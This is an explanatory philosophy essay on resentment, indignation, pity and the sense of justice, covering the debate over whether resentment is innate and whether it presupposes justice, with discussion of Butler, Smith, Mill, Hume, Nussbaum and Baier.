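# Reactive attitudes and the sense of justice

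## Resentment, indignation, pity and the sense of justice

Resentment is anger at someone for a perceived wrong or slight to oneself. Indignation is anger at someone for a perceived wrong, typically to another person. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued over where these feelings come from and what a creature must already understand to have them. Psychologists later contributed experiments on infants, on monkeys and on adults bargaining over money, and computer scientists have recently built artificial agents that behave in some respects as if they had such feelings. People in this debate often talk past one another because "resentment", "presuppose" and "innate" each have several meanings.

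### One wrong and the responses to it

Marta spends six weeks on a sales forecast. Her colleague Colin presents it to the directors as his own work, and a month later they promote him. Joan, who shares an office with both of them, watched Marta do the work.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson coined the term "reactive attitude" for felt responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that someone's conduct shows. If Colin wrongs Marta, she resents it, and Joan, who lost nothing by it, is indignant. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates the difference with a stranger's deliberate insult, which warrants my resentment if he aims it at me and my indignation if he aims it at a third person. Colin, if he has a conscience, feels guilt, which Mason places among a person's reactions to his own ill will or indifference towards others. According to *Respect and the Reactive Attitudes*,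 when Marta resents Colin, she calls on him to feel guilt and on witnesses such as Joan to feel indignation.

The definition of indignation includes the word "typically" because people can also be indignant at an impertinent remark addressed to themselves, as Drummond points out in *Anger and Indignation*. He thinks anger and indignation differ mainly in focus, with anger directed first at the offender and indignation at the offence or the institutions that let it happen. Marta could easily feel both anger at Colin and indignation about a firm where such conduct gets a man promoted.

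Joan may also pity Marta. Pity is pain at another's suffering, with concern for the sufferer, and it does not require anyone to be at fault. If Marta had missed the promotion because she was in hospital, Joan would pity her just the same but have nobody to be indignant at. Aristotle connected the two feelings more closely, defining pity, as Drummond reports, as pain at someone's undeserved misfortune and indignation as pain at someone's undeserved good fortune. On these definitions, Joan's pity for Marta and her indignation at Colin's promotion would both depend on what she thinks each of them deserved. The first definition of pity does not involve desert, so someone can pity a burglar who breaks his leg while escaping and still think he deserved it.

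Finally, there is plain annoyance. Suppose Colin is innocent and a server failure wiped the forecast the night before the meeting. Marta has lost as much as before, and she may well swear at the machine. Psychologists call this frustration. *Chapter 9*, the anger chapter of a Penn State textbook, quotes a definition of frustration as an unexpected external obstacle to a goal one expected to reach. Drummond gives the examples of a parent who trips over a toy and gets angry at the child, and a driver who pounds the dashboard because the car will not start. Such cases involve a harm but no wrong, if a wrong is a harm (or an attempt at one) for which somebody is responsible and which he cannot justify.

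Psychologists disagree about whether anger as such involves the thought of a wrong. Roseman (2018), in *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System*, includes thoughts about undeserved harm among the features of typical anger. Miceli (2019), in *Anger and Its Cousins*, objects that treating anger as a response to wrongdoing obscures how it differs from resentment and indignation, which share a core with anger but involve different beliefs and goals. The objection matters most for infants and animals. A baby who screams when someone takes a toy away cannot say, as an adult could, whether she feels wronged or merely thwarted.

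The sense of justice is the capacity to see acts as just or unjust and to be moved by that. A director who sees that Colin cheated but does not care has only the first part of this capacity. Marta's dog growls at Colin because Marta is upset, but it does not see his act as unjust. The capacity does not require a theory of justice, and it is distinct from any particular rule. Crediting a forecast to whoever drew it up, for example, is a local custom. In a ministry, officials draft speeches that the minister delivers as her own, and nobody feels wronged. So the capacity might be the same everywhere while the acts that trigger it differ from one office to the next.

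### What "presuppose" can mean

The claim that resentment presupposes a sense of justice may be about the content of resentment, meaning that to resent someone is to think that they wronged you. On this reading, if Marta does not think that Colin wronged her, what she feels toward him is not resentment.

He may instead mean that accepting principles of justice causes people to feel resentment. Marta resents Colin because she accepts that credit belongs to the person who did the work, and she wouldn't resent him if she didn't accept that principle.

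Or he may mean that resentment is fitting only where there was a wrong. This claim is not about what goes on in Marta's head. In Mason's example, a passenger on a crowded bus treads hard on someone's toe. Resentment is out of place if the bus swerved and threw him there, but arguably not if he did it to get to the last seat first, even though the pain may be the same.

Each claim's requirement can be met when the others are not. Suppose that Colin did credit Marta, but on a slide that a director's assistant deleted, and that she does not know this. She resents him and thinks he wronged her, as the content claim requires, but he did not wrong her, so her resentment is unwarranted.

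Now suppose that Colin really did cheat, but that Marta cheerfully puts her own name on the trainees' work and accepts no principle about credit. She was furious at losing the promotion, and only afterwards thought "he wronged me", as a way to justify her fury. He did wrong her, and she believes it, but no principle produced her anger. Some philosophers think that the feeling generally comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* describes sentimentalists as those who take the feeling and the judgement of wrongness to be intimately related, with the feeling as primary.

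A principle can also explain someone's anger without the thought that she was wronged. Marta accepts the rule about credit so thoroughly that she gets angry whenever she sees her work under another name. After learning about the deleted slide, she no longer thinks that Colin wronged her, but she stays angry with him for the rest of the afternoon. Anyone who accepts the content claim has to say that this remaining anger is not resentment, which suggests how strong the claim is.

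A person can feel an emotion without any idea of what makes it fitting. Fear is fitting only where there is danger, yet a baby can be afraid without any idea of danger. Similarly, one could hold that resentment is a sudden feeling that involves no thought and does not depend on principles, but is warranted only when somebody has done wrong.

### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" has many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) cites the biologist Patrick Bateson, who in 1991 counted at least six in use. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later listed twenty-six candidate definitions. Four meanings matter most to the question of whether resentment is innate.

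The simplest meaning of "innate" is "present at birth". Observing newborns would provide some relevant evidence but settle little, since a newborn presumably has no notion that people mean anything by what they do. People also call many traits innate that appear late, such as those of puberty. And a trait's early appearance does not show that experience played no part in it. Bateson's own work on imprinting, in which young birds attach themselves to a parent, showed that early traits are often highly sensitive to particular features of the surroundings.

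In the argument over whether justice comes from nature or from upbringing and convention, the relevant sense of "innate" is "developing reliably without teaching", whether or not the trait is present at birth. The most direct test is the deprivation experiment, in which an animal is raised in isolation to see whether the trait still appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts songbirds that produce their species' song even when reared in silence with others that need sessions with a tutor. Nobody can do this to children, so researchers look for responses that emerge before adults have had much chance to instil them.

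In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers uses a stricter sense of "innate", meaning simply "unlearned", and counts as learning any process that extracts information from input according to rules. A toddler who notices that his brother gets shouted at for grabbing, and draws his own conclusion, has learned something without being taught. An experiment that rules out teaching may therefore not rule out learning.

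A third meaning is "found in all societies", and the evidence for it is cross-cultural comparison. The Penn State textbook's *Chapter 9* reviews a 1997 study in which Scherer asked people in several world regions to recall a time they were angry. On average, they described it as unpleasant, unexpected, an obstacle to their goals, unfair, and slightly immoral. The mention of unfairness is suggestive. But the figures are averages over all the regions, and Scherer also found cultural differences. Because people reported both unfairness and an obstacle to their goals, the study also doesn't show which of the two made them angry.

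Universality is also compatible with learning. The philosopher Stephen Stich observed that everybody believes water quenches thirst, yet it would be odd to call that belief innate. A society of placid people would not show that resentment is learned, either, because innate traits can change, as Carruthers stresses. Humans have an innate aversion to bitter tastes, but many come to enjoy them.

The last meaning is "shared with other animals". The evidence comes from comparing species, and it bears on innateness only if we also infer that humans and monkeys probably inherited what they have in common. *Infer with care* criticises a general argument of this type, which concludes that human minds develop largely by innate means because animal minds do. Resentment raises a separate difficulty, because a human and a monkey might behave alike while only the human thinks that anyone has done wrong.

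It is easy to establish one of these properties and then assume another without arguing for it. Some philosophers, including Paul Griffiths, would drop the word from science for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* keeps it because so many influential researchers still use it to frame their views. That is a weak reason, since psychologists published over 600 works on instinct in Britain and America between 1900 and 1920, by the count in the encyclopedia's other entry, and hardly anyone cites them now. Carruthers has a better reason for keeping the word. He treats early emergence, universality and the likelihood that a trait is an evolutionary adaptation as evidence that it is unlearned, and as stronger evidence when combined, but he does not equate any of them with being unlearned.

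Intuition is a poor substitute for such evidence, particularly with moral feelings. In questionnaires by Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people were less ready to call a behaviour innate if it was morally unacceptable than if it was good. Someone who thinks resentment is ugly may, for that reason alone, suppose that people learn it from others.

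### The puzzle

Put the content claim together with innateness and there is trouble. Four statements, each with something to be said for it, cannot all be true:

1. Resentment develops without teaching.
2. To resent is to think oneself wronged.
3. Nobody can think himself wronged without an idea of justice.
4. Justice is a human invention, and each child has to get the idea of it from other people.

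The first three claims imply that a child who has not been taught about justice already has some idea of it, so the idea seems to be innate as well. If the fourth is true, either a child feels resentment only after having absorbed the rules, or the untaught child feels only anger at a loss, without the thought that would make it resentment.

People have doubted each statement, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether justice is natural. An innate idea of justice is not obviously absurd. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume held that all concepts derive from experience, but the opposing view has serious defenders, and *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) gives a book-length rationalist account of the origins of concepts. The third statement is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Marta certainly learned the custom about credit for forecasts, but the thought "he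 did that to me on purpose, and he had no reason to" is much cruder, and it might be enough for resentment without amounting to an idea of justice.

The puzzle depends on these senses of the words. If "innate" means only "found in all societies", the first and fourth statements are compatible, since every society might have invented justice independently and then taught its children to resent breaches of it. If "presuppose" concerns only fittingness, the second statement can be dropped, because a child could resent long before it had any idea of justice, and the only issue would be whether its resentment was ever warranted. The explanatory reading makes the puzzle harder to solve, because an untaught child who resents would then have to accept principles of justice, which requires much more than a rough idea of justice.

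Are resentment and indignation innate, and in which sense of the word? Do they presuppose a sense of justice in their content, in their explanation, or only in what makes them fitting? And how are they related to pity? For example, does Joan's indignation on Marta's behalf arise from pity for her? If the directors sack Colin and he breaks down, can Joan pity him and still be indignant at what he did?

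## Anger at a stone: Butler and Smith on resentment

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), remarked that we are angry for a moment even at a stone that hurts us. A child beats it, a dog barks at it, and a hot-tempered man may curse it. The anger usually passes quickly, because we realize after a moment's thought that there is no point in taking revenge on something that cannot feel. If this brief anger counts as resentment, people can resent without thinking that anyone has wronged them. Otherwise, resentment requires something more, perhaps a sense of justice. Joseph Butler, an Anglican preacher, had argued a generation before Smith that resentment does require something more.

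### Butler's two kinds of anger

Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), asks why a benevolent God would give people a passion that seems the opposite of benevolence. To answer, he distinguishes sudden anger from settled resentment. Sudden anger is an instinct, like shutting one's eyes when something seems about to fall into them. Violence, opposition or a sudden hurt sets it off, often before the person has considered whether anyone is at fault. Infants and animals have it too, so Butler concludes that it does not depend on reason. Settled resentment responds to injury, by which he means a moral wrong rather than mere harm. A wrong can provoke either kind of anger, but a harm that nobody takes for a wrong naturally provokes only the sudden kind.

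Butler thinks the purpose of sudden anger is self-defence. In places without a regular government, he says, people often have no time to think, and anyone who does not resist at once will die. The purpose of settled resentment, in his view, is to prevent and remedy injustice. People hold back from injuring others because they fear the resentment of those they would injure, and angry victims usually bring criminals to justice. Butler wishes people did this from cool reflection on what society needs, but he doubts they often do. He also thinks resentment offsets pity. If we felt towards a murderer exactly as we feel towards an innocent man, compassion would make it very painful to punish him, and we would often fail to do it.

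To show what settled resentment responds to, Butler asks his listeners to imagine reading an invented story of villainy. They will feel indignation and some desire for the villain to be punished, even if his plan fails. They would feel the same if the story were true, and probably more strongly if they knew the people in it. If they were the victims, the feeling would be stronger still and last longer, but Butler says it would be the same in kind. So in his view resentment and indignation are one passion, which people feel more keenly on their own behalf because they care more about themselves. When Colin takes the credit for Marta's forecast, her resentment and Joan's indignation would differ only in strength and duration.

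Butler's other evidence is that resentment varies with the degree of fault. We resent an injury more if it comes from a friend or from someone who owes us a favour, and less if the offender acted from inadvertence, strong temptation or a mistake. But people also resent a completed crime more than an equally wicked one that somebody foiled. Butler replies that the loss makes them feel the injustice more vividly. This may be true, but it is hard to see how he could distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the loss itself makes them angrier.

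He adds that people would think a man deranged if he coolly resented a harm that did not even seem to him to be a wrong. This is the content claim, that to resent is to think oneself wronged, restricted to settled anger. Butler seems to break his own rule when he includes lasting anger at someone who innocently caused us pain among the abuses of resentment. He calls this as absurd as settled anger at an inanimate thing, but he evidently thinks it happens. His claim must then be about resentment as God made it, before habit and self-love distort it. His examples give much less support to the idea that resentment is innate, because he was preaching to adults who had learned long before what villainy was.

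### A stone, a dog and a person

For Smith, a complete and proper object of resentment must have caused pain, be able to feel pain, and have caused the pain deliberately, from a design that we disapprove of. The pain arouses the resentment. The angry person wants to return what he suffered, so he can satisfy his resentment only against something that can feel. The design makes complete satisfaction possible and also increases his anger.

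A stone has only caused pain, so the anger it arouses has no proper object. But Smith notices that reflection does not always end anger at things. If a tool accidentally kills a friend of ours, we take pleasure in burning or destroying it, and we might think ourselves rather heartless if we didn't. He agrees with Butler that such vengeance is absurd, but his example suggests that decent people take it and even expect it of themselves.

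Unlike a stone, a dog can feel, and people punish dogs that bite. If an ox gores someone to death, the family will insist that it be killed, which Smith thinks they want partly for safety and partly as revenge. But killing the ox does not fully satisfy them, because a resentful person chiefly wants his enemy to know why he is suffering, to repent, and to see that his victim did not deserve such treatment, and an ox can do none of this.

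A person can meet all three conditions. When someone injures us, Smith writes, we are most enraged by "the little account which he seems to make of us", and this often angers us more than the damage does. On this view, Marta would be angriest at Colin's apparent belief that her six weeks of work were his to use. P. F. Strawson later put similar emphasis on intention. Smith also thinks that a fair-minded victim cannot resent an enemy who acted quite properly and did what the victim would have done in his place.

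Smith knew that people are often less fair-minded than this. If a man throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without looking and hits nobody, people think he deserves some mild punishment. If the stone killed a passer-by, the old law of Scotland allowed the courts to put him to death, which Smith thought far too severe but not entirely contrary to natural feeling. In another example, a rider who cannot control his frightened horse runs someone down. He hurries over to apologise and offer compensation, hoping to calm what Smith calls the victim's "animal resentment". Smith considers this resentment unjust, but he thinks that even an impartial bystander makes some allowance for it.

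So the three conditions determine when resentment is fitting, but pain alone can be enough to make people feel it. Smith even lists resentment among the passions that humans share with animals. He can therefore accept that only a wrong warrants resentment and still deny that every resentful creature thinks itself wronged.

### From indignation to justice

Smith uses "sympathy" to mean coming to share another person's feeling, whatever that feeling is. A bystander who sees one man beating another imagines himself in the victim's place, shares his distress, and begins to share his anger too. But Smith says the bystander's sympathy is divided, because he also fears for the man the victim is angry at. He therefore has to consider the attacker's motives by imagining himself in the attacker's place. If he finds that he would have felt and acted in the same way, he cannot share the victim's anger,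 however badly hurt the victim is. For example, a crowd may pity a murderer who rages at his judge from the scaffold, but nobody shares his resentment.

If the bystander instead finds the attacker's motives repugnant, he shares the victim's anger, which Smith calls sympathetic indignation. The sense of demerit, or the sense that someone deserves punishment, combines this shared anger with dislike of the offender's motives. For Smith, an action appears to deserve punishment when it appears to be a proper object of resentment, and resentment is proper when every impartial spectator would share it.

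The victim need not feel any resentment himself. When a man is murdered, bystanders feel on his behalf the resentment they suppose he would have felt. Joan could likewise be indignant for Marta before Marta had heard about the presentation. Joan's pity and indignation would both come from imagining herself in Marta's position, and Smith thinks that imagining a victim's distress makes us angrier at whoever caused it. But pity can also weaken indignation. Once an offender is defeated and about to be punished, humane people begin to pity him and want to let him off. They then have to remind themselves that mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent. Butler relied on indignation to restrain pity, whereas Smith here relies on compassion for mankind to restrain compassion for the offender.

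Smith derives the rules of justice from cases where spectators share the victim's resentment. A man who refuses to help an old benefactor behaves hatefully, but he does no positive harm, so nobody thinks others may force him to be grateful. If he robs his benefactor, spectators share the benefactor's resentment and approve of using force to stop or punish him. Justice in this sense mostly requires us to leave others alone, and Smith says we can often satisfy it "by sitting still and doing nothing". He acknowledges that people also use the word more broadly, as when they say we do someone an injustice by failing to give him the esteem he merits.

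Smith ranks the rules of justice by how much resentment a breach arouses. Rules protecting life and the body come first, then those protecting property, and then those protecting what others have promised us, because it is worse to lose what we have than to miss what we only expected. When the offender imagines how spectators see him, he feels remorse, which includes shame, fear of punishment, and pity for his victim. Vaccari (2023), in *Hume on Justice as a Virtue*, reads Smith as using natural resentment to explain how people recognise injustice and why they generally refrain from it. Hume, by contrast, traces the rules of justice to a convention based on self-interest.

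Smith agrees with a common view of his day that society would fall apart if injustice went unpunished, but he denies that this is why people approve of punishing it. He compares the mistake to confusing the purpose of a watch's wheels, which is to tell the time, with the spring that turns them. His best case is a sentry who falls asleep on duty and is executed under the laws of war. Onlookers may accept that the punishment is necessary and even just, but they would be glad to save him. The same onlookers would be furious if a murderer escaped punishment. Smith argues that if concern for society produced their approval in both cases, they should feel much the same about both.

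Smith calls people's approval of punishment "immediate and instinctive" and compares it with hunger. The comparison is persuasive against the idea that people work out the social benefits of punishment before they approve of it. It is weaker evidence that their approval comes from nature, because adults also react immediately to things they learned to hate as children.

### Mill's analysis

A century later, John Stuart Mill took up the same feeling in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He believed that the general happiness is the standard of right and wrong, so he had to explain why justice feels so much more binding than usefulness. He first analysed the idea of injustice, which he took to involve a wrong done to a particular person who had a right to better treatment. Then he turned to the feeling that accompanies the idea.

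According to Mill, the desire to punish, which is one part of the sense of justice, is "the natural feeling of retaliation or vengeance", extended by intellect and sympathy. Other animals defend themselves and their young. Human beings can sympathise with their whole country or with mankind, and they are intelligent enough to see that a threat to everyone's security is also a threat to their own, so they want to retaliate for injuries that others suffer. Mill sees nothing moral in the desire to retaliate itself. It becomes moral when people direct it at conduct that harms the general interest.

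Like Smith, Mill starts with an impulse that requires no idea of justice. For Smith, the impulse has moral standing if an impartial spectator would share it after considering the particular offender's motives. Mill judges it by the interests of society. If executing sleeping sentries protects the army, his analysis implies that the wish to punish a sentry could be as moral as the wish to punish a murderer, even if people feel it much less strongly. Smith need not disagree, because he says he is asking how people actually come to approve of punishment, not how a perfect being would. Vaccari thinks usefulness is also important in Smith's theory, since it extends justice to acts that do no present harm but threaten society's future interests.

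Mill and Butler disagree about what would follow if resentment were innate. Butler thought that resentment demonstrates to everyone who feels it that the rules of justice ought to guide his conduct. Mill replies, in effect, that even if nature gives us a feeling of justice, reason may need to correct that feeling, as it does other instincts.

### Does Smith assume what he sets out to explain?

If people acquire a sense of justice by sharing one another's resentment, some resentment must first exist that does not depend on that sense. Anger at pain seems to qualify, but Smith's spectator shares this anger only when he disapproves of what the offender intended. If disapproving of an intention means finding it unjust, the explanation is circular.

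Smith can reply that to disapprove of a motive is only to imagine being in the agent's place and find that one cannot share it. We can have this reaction to motives that wrong nobody. One of his examples is a man who gives away an estate because the recipient has the same name. We find his motive silly and think he is owed little gratitude, but we don't accuse him of injustice. The "by design" condition therefore does involve a judgement about motives, but one more basic than a judgement about justice.

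Smith's description of the victim raises a harder problem. He says that the offender's unreasonable preference for himself, and the injustice it seems to involve, enrage her, and that she wants to make him aware of what he owes her. This victim already has an idea of justice, so explaining that idea by her resentment would be circular. Smith can avoid the circle if resentment changes as people grow up. A small child gets angry whenever another child hurts her. Onlookers take her side only some of the time, and she gradually learns to see her quarrels as they do. Eventually, when someone hurts her, she can also think that he had no business treating her that way. The idea of justice would then grow out of early anger and later become part of adult resentment.

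Smith does not set out this history in his chapters on resentment, and readers can easily miss the change because he uses the same word for the child's anger and the adult's. Butler clearly distinguishes the two kinds of anger but does not explain how anyone gets from one to the other.

The spectator also may not always be able to do without rules. Smith imagines a race for wealth and honours. Spectators let a competitor run as hard as he can, but if he jostles a rival or throws him down, they turn against him because he has violated "fair play". Both the honest winner and the cheat put themselves first, so the spectators seem to need a rule to tell them apart. Smith could answer that the rival who is knocked over is hurt, while the one who loses is only disappointed. This seems right for physical harm, but it does not help much with Marta's forecast. Whether Colin took something from her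 depends on the local custom about credit, and a spectator has to know that custom to tell whether anyone was injured. Smith's account is therefore most convincing about violence and least so about property and credit.

### The wish for payback

Smith says that if our father's murderer dies of a fever, our resentment remains unsatisfied, because we wanted to make him suffer for the murder ourselves. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks this sort of wish is always a mistake. She argued in *Transitional Anger* (2015) that anger is irrational because it rests in some cases on magical thinking and in others on bad values.

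As *Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) explains, Nussbaum holds that anger always includes the thought that it would be good if the wrongdoer somehow suffered. If Marta is thinking about the injury itself, she makes what Nussbaum calls the payback error, because Colin's disgrace will not give her back the lost promotion or the month of watching him enjoy the credit. If she is thinking about her standing relative to his, his disgrace might improve it, but then she makes the status error of caring too much about rank. Nussbaum would have her move on to "transition-anger" and look for ways to put things right and improve the future. Nussbaum's models for this are Gandhi and Martin Luther King. In a lecture reported in Victoria University of Wellington's *Anger, and the politics of blame* (2018), she said people can keep up a determined protest against injustice while letting go of the fantasy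 of payback.

Taylor (2019), in *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation*, denies that resentment must include a wish for retribution. People in political struggles often resent how others treat them but want rights or respect. She also thinks that Nussbaum misreads Butler, who considered it an abuse of resentment to inflict pain merely to gratify it. On status, she replies that dignity is fragile and that people are right to resent deliberate affronts to it. She takes from Smith the idea that a resentful person should moderate her anger until others can share it. This moderation preserves her dignity and recognises the offender as a fellow human being.

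Smith is a slightly awkward ally for Taylor, because he says that resentment cannot be fully satisfied unless the offender grieves in his turn. But he also says that its main aim is to make the offender understand what he did and repent. There is nothing magical about this aim, because if Colin comes to see that he treated Marta badly, something has really changed, and a sincere apology might be enough. Nussbaum could object that Marta is still worrying about her status in Colin's eyes. In Smith's description, though, the victim objects to the offender putting himself above her. She can want him to treat her as an equal without wanting to outrank him, and that does not seem vain.

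Smith would agree with much of what Nussbaum says about how people behave. He thought resentment is excessive a hundred times for every time it is moderate, and that when it is excessive, bystanders rightly side with its target. But he also thought we despise a person who has too little sense of the injuries done to her. Nussbaum and Taylor could probably agree that Marta should complain to the directors and ask for a rule about credit, but they would find it harder to agree on whether she may also want Colin to feel the pain of guilt.

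## Hume's creatures too weak to make their resentment felt

Smith derived the rules of justice from resentment that onlookers can share. His friend David Hume thought that resentment is natural but that people had to invent justice. One consequence appears in a thought experiment in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing we wanted. Their only protection would be our compassion and kindness. If one of them spent a summer building a hut and a man wanted it, the creature would have to give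 it up at once. On this view, beating the creature would be inhumane, but taking its hut would not be theft, because the creature only ever held it by our permission.

Hume then turns to real cases. He says that animals are plainly in this position, though he leaves it to others to decide how far they can reason. He is more guarded about the peoples whom Europeans colonised, whom he calls "barbarous Indians". The Europeans' superiority, he writes, "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same relation to them as to animals, and we threw off justice and even humanity in treating them. The wording suggests that the colonists were wrong, presumably because the people they robbed could fight back. In many nations, he adds, men have reduced women to a similar slavery and left them unable to own property. Men acting together are strong enough to keep up this "severe tyranny", but Hume believes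 that women can usually break up the alliance by charm and persuasion, and so share the rights of society. This was too optimistic, since under the English law of his day a husband controlled most of what his wife owned.

### Justice only where it is useful

Hume excludes the creatures because he thinks justice is a virtue only insofar as it is useful to society. He argues for this by imagining conditions in which justice would have no use. If nature gave everyone everything without work, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need promises or boundary stones. Extreme want or danger also suspends the rules of justice. After a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever will save them, whoever owned it, and a good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword. Justice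 is useful in ordinary life, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of acting more fairly.

Hume concludes that a rule against taking what we liked from the weak creatures would be useless, because the strong would lose nothing by taking it. But a creature would find a rule protecting its hut very useful. Hume can ignore this because he is asking what is useful to society, and he denies that we and the creatures would form one. Society, he says, supposes "a degree of equality", and here there would be only command and obedience. His conclusion therefore depends on power, because power determines who belongs to the society.

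Hume mostly uses "justice" to mean respect for property and promises, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word. He thinks the laws of humanity would still forbid us to treat the creatures cruelly.

### Why repay a loan?

In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that justice is an artificial virtue, one that exists only because people have set up a convention. His argument, in the section *Justice, Whether a Natural or Artificial Virtue?*, starts from the claim that when we praise an act, we are admiring its motive, and the act is only a sign of that motive. If we blame a man for not helping and then learn that he wanted to but something prevented him, we take back the blame and think as well of him as if he had helped.

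Suppose an act's virtue came from the wish to do what is virtuous. The act would already have to be virtuous for anyone to have that wish about it, so the wish could not be what made it virtuous. To avoid this circle, Hume concludes that every kind of virtuous act must first have had some other motive. We blame a neglectful father for lacking natural affection, and Hume thinks caring for children could not be a duty if parents had no such affection. He accepts that people sometimes act from duty alone, as when a man who feels no gratitude behaves gratefully because he thinks he ought to. But this behaviour counts as virtuous only because gratitude is a common human motive, which the man is trying to acquire or pretending to have.

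Hume applies this to a loan. Someone has lent me money and asks for it back after the agreed date, and Hume asks what reason I have to repay it. A person with a civilised upbringing can answer that honesty requires it, but someone in a "rude and more natural condition" would not understand this answer. He would ask what is honest about repaying the money, and to answer him we would need a motive other than honesty.

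Hume finds no adequate natural motive for repaying a loan. Self-interest often favors keeping the money, and he thinks that, unrestrained, it is the source of all injustice. Concern for the public cannot be the motive either, because I would still owe the money if the loan were secret and repaying it set no public example, and people who pay their debts seldom think about anything so remote. Nor can it be a general love of mankind, which Hume thinks we lack, although the suffering of any creature affects us when we see it close up. Kindness to the lender also fails as the motive, because I must repay him even if he is my enemy, a miser who will never spend the money, or a debauchee whom it will harm, and even if my own family needs it badly.

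Hume concludes that the sense of justice arises "artificially, though necessarily from education, and human conventions". He thinks its rules are not arbitrary, because an inventive species was bound to invent something so obvious and necessary, and he is willing to call them laws of nature.

One can reject the argument's first step by saying that repaying a loan is right whatever the motive, because the money belongs to the lender. Hume would then ask what makes the money in my pocket the lender's, and he thinks only a convention can make it so.

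In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume separates the question of how people set up the rules of justice from why we think it morally good to keep them. His answer to the first is self-interest. As Vaccari explains, Hume thinks that only greed can restrain greed, once experience has taught people the benefits of cooperation. Each household leaves its neighbours' grain alone on the understanding that they will do the same for it. A single just act may do harm, as when a borrower returns money to a miser. In the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume says that the benefit comes only from general observance of the rule. Kindness does not depend in this way on what other people do. In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, Hume gives the example of a parent who rushes to help a child without considering what anyone else is doing.

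People morally approve of keeping the rules because they see that society could not survive without them. Hume says that education and habit then make us so used to blaming injustice that we often do it without thinking about the consequences. The borrower can then repay the money simply because it is honest to do so. This removes the circle, because the convention gave people a reason to repay loans before anyone thought of repayment as a virtue. Vaccari argues that, for Hume, a just person keeps the rules for their own sake, and rejects the reading that Humean justice is only enlightened self-interest.

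### Resentment as an instinct

Hume thinks resentment does not depend on convention. In the *Treatise*, he lists it with benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He writes that when another person injures him, he often feels a violent resentment that makes him desire the offender's punishment, regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself.

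In *Of the direct passions*, Hume traces the desire to punish our enemies to a "perfectly unaccountable" instinct, and compares it with hunger and lust. He thinks most passions arise because we expect pleasure or pain, but with these instincts the desire comes first and the pleasure depends on it. A hungry man enjoys bread because he is hungry, and a resentful man enjoys his enemy's punishment because he already wanted it. This gives Marta a partial defence against Nussbaum's charge that the wish for payback is irrational. For Hume, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if we choose means that will not achieve its end. If Marta wants Colin disgraced but does not expect this to undo her loss, Hume would not consider her desire irrational.

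In the *Enquiry*, Hume contrasts the sense of justice with instincts such as hunger, thirst and resentment. He says justice comes either from reflecting on what is useful to society or from an original instinct of this kind. If it were an instinct, we would have to recognise property by nature, and he asks who has ever heard of such an instinct. He thinks it would take ten thousand of them, because people acquire property by work, inheritance, contract and long possession, and judges and parliaments can transfer it. He adds that birds of one species build the same nest in every country, while people build many kinds of house. Hume accepts that all houses have roofs and walls, and that property laws are broadly alike everywhere. He explains these similarities by people's similar needs, so he does not treat them as proof of instinct.

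This is a good argument against an innate law of inheritance. It is less effective against the idea that children develop a rough sense of unfair treatment without being taught, and that each society then attaches this sense to its own rules, just as people may share a natural desire for shelter but build different houses.

If resentment is an instinct, one can still ask what triggers it. In *Difficulties solv'd*, Hume partly agrees with the view that we hate people only for harm they intend. His reason is that an act is over in a moment, and an intention connects it with something lasting in the person who did it. He is writing there about hatred and anger, which he says elsewhere always go together. He also says that the main part of an injury is the contempt or hatred it reveals, which is close to what Smith said twenty years later.

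People often become enraged over injuries that they admit were accidental. The rage soon passes, but Hume takes it as evidence that being hurt and being angry are naturally connected. Even harm that we know to be just can anger us. Almost all criminals bear ill will towards the judge who sentences them, even when they know they deserve it, and candidates for the same post treat each other as enemies although their motives are equally respectable.

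Hume also noticed that when someone harms us, we tend to imagine that he is guilty, because we are looking for reasons to justify our anger. "Here," he writes, "the idea of injury produces not the passion, but arises from it." If Hume is right, the thought "he wronged me" cannot cause the anger in such cases. But one could still hold that the anger becomes resentment only when we have this thought. Hume does not settle this, partly because, as Vaccari observes, he never examines resentment systematically.

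Hume therefore accepts both that resentment develops without teaching and that justice is a human invention. These views are consistent if a person can feel wronged without any idea of justice. Hume's remark about contempt suggests how this could happen, since someone who has never heard of property can still notice that another person despises him. Thomas Reid, a critic and contemporary of Hume, replied that the idea of an injury includes the idea of justice.

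### Baier and Vaccari on what resentment does

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads the passage about the weak creatures as an addition to Hume's theory. In the *Treatise*, the conditions for justice were moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The *Enquiry* adds rough equality, which Hume measures by people's ability to make others feel their resentment. Baier thinks reflecting on women led him to add this condition. The *Treatise* has a chapter on the duties of chastity and modesty that convention imposes on women, partly so that men can know which children are theirs. It was natural for him to ask next whether women had been parties to these conventions, and whether the conventions served their interests.

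Baier objects that Hume seems to assume that rules protect only the people who make them. Children make no laws, but the laws that adults agree on can give children rights. She suggests that the most charitable interpretation of Hume is that the weak cannot depend on the strong to adopt rules that protect them. This claim is sensible but weaker than Hume's. He wrote that it is a "necessary consequence" of the creatures' weakness that we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, not merely that we might fail to adopt rules that protect them.

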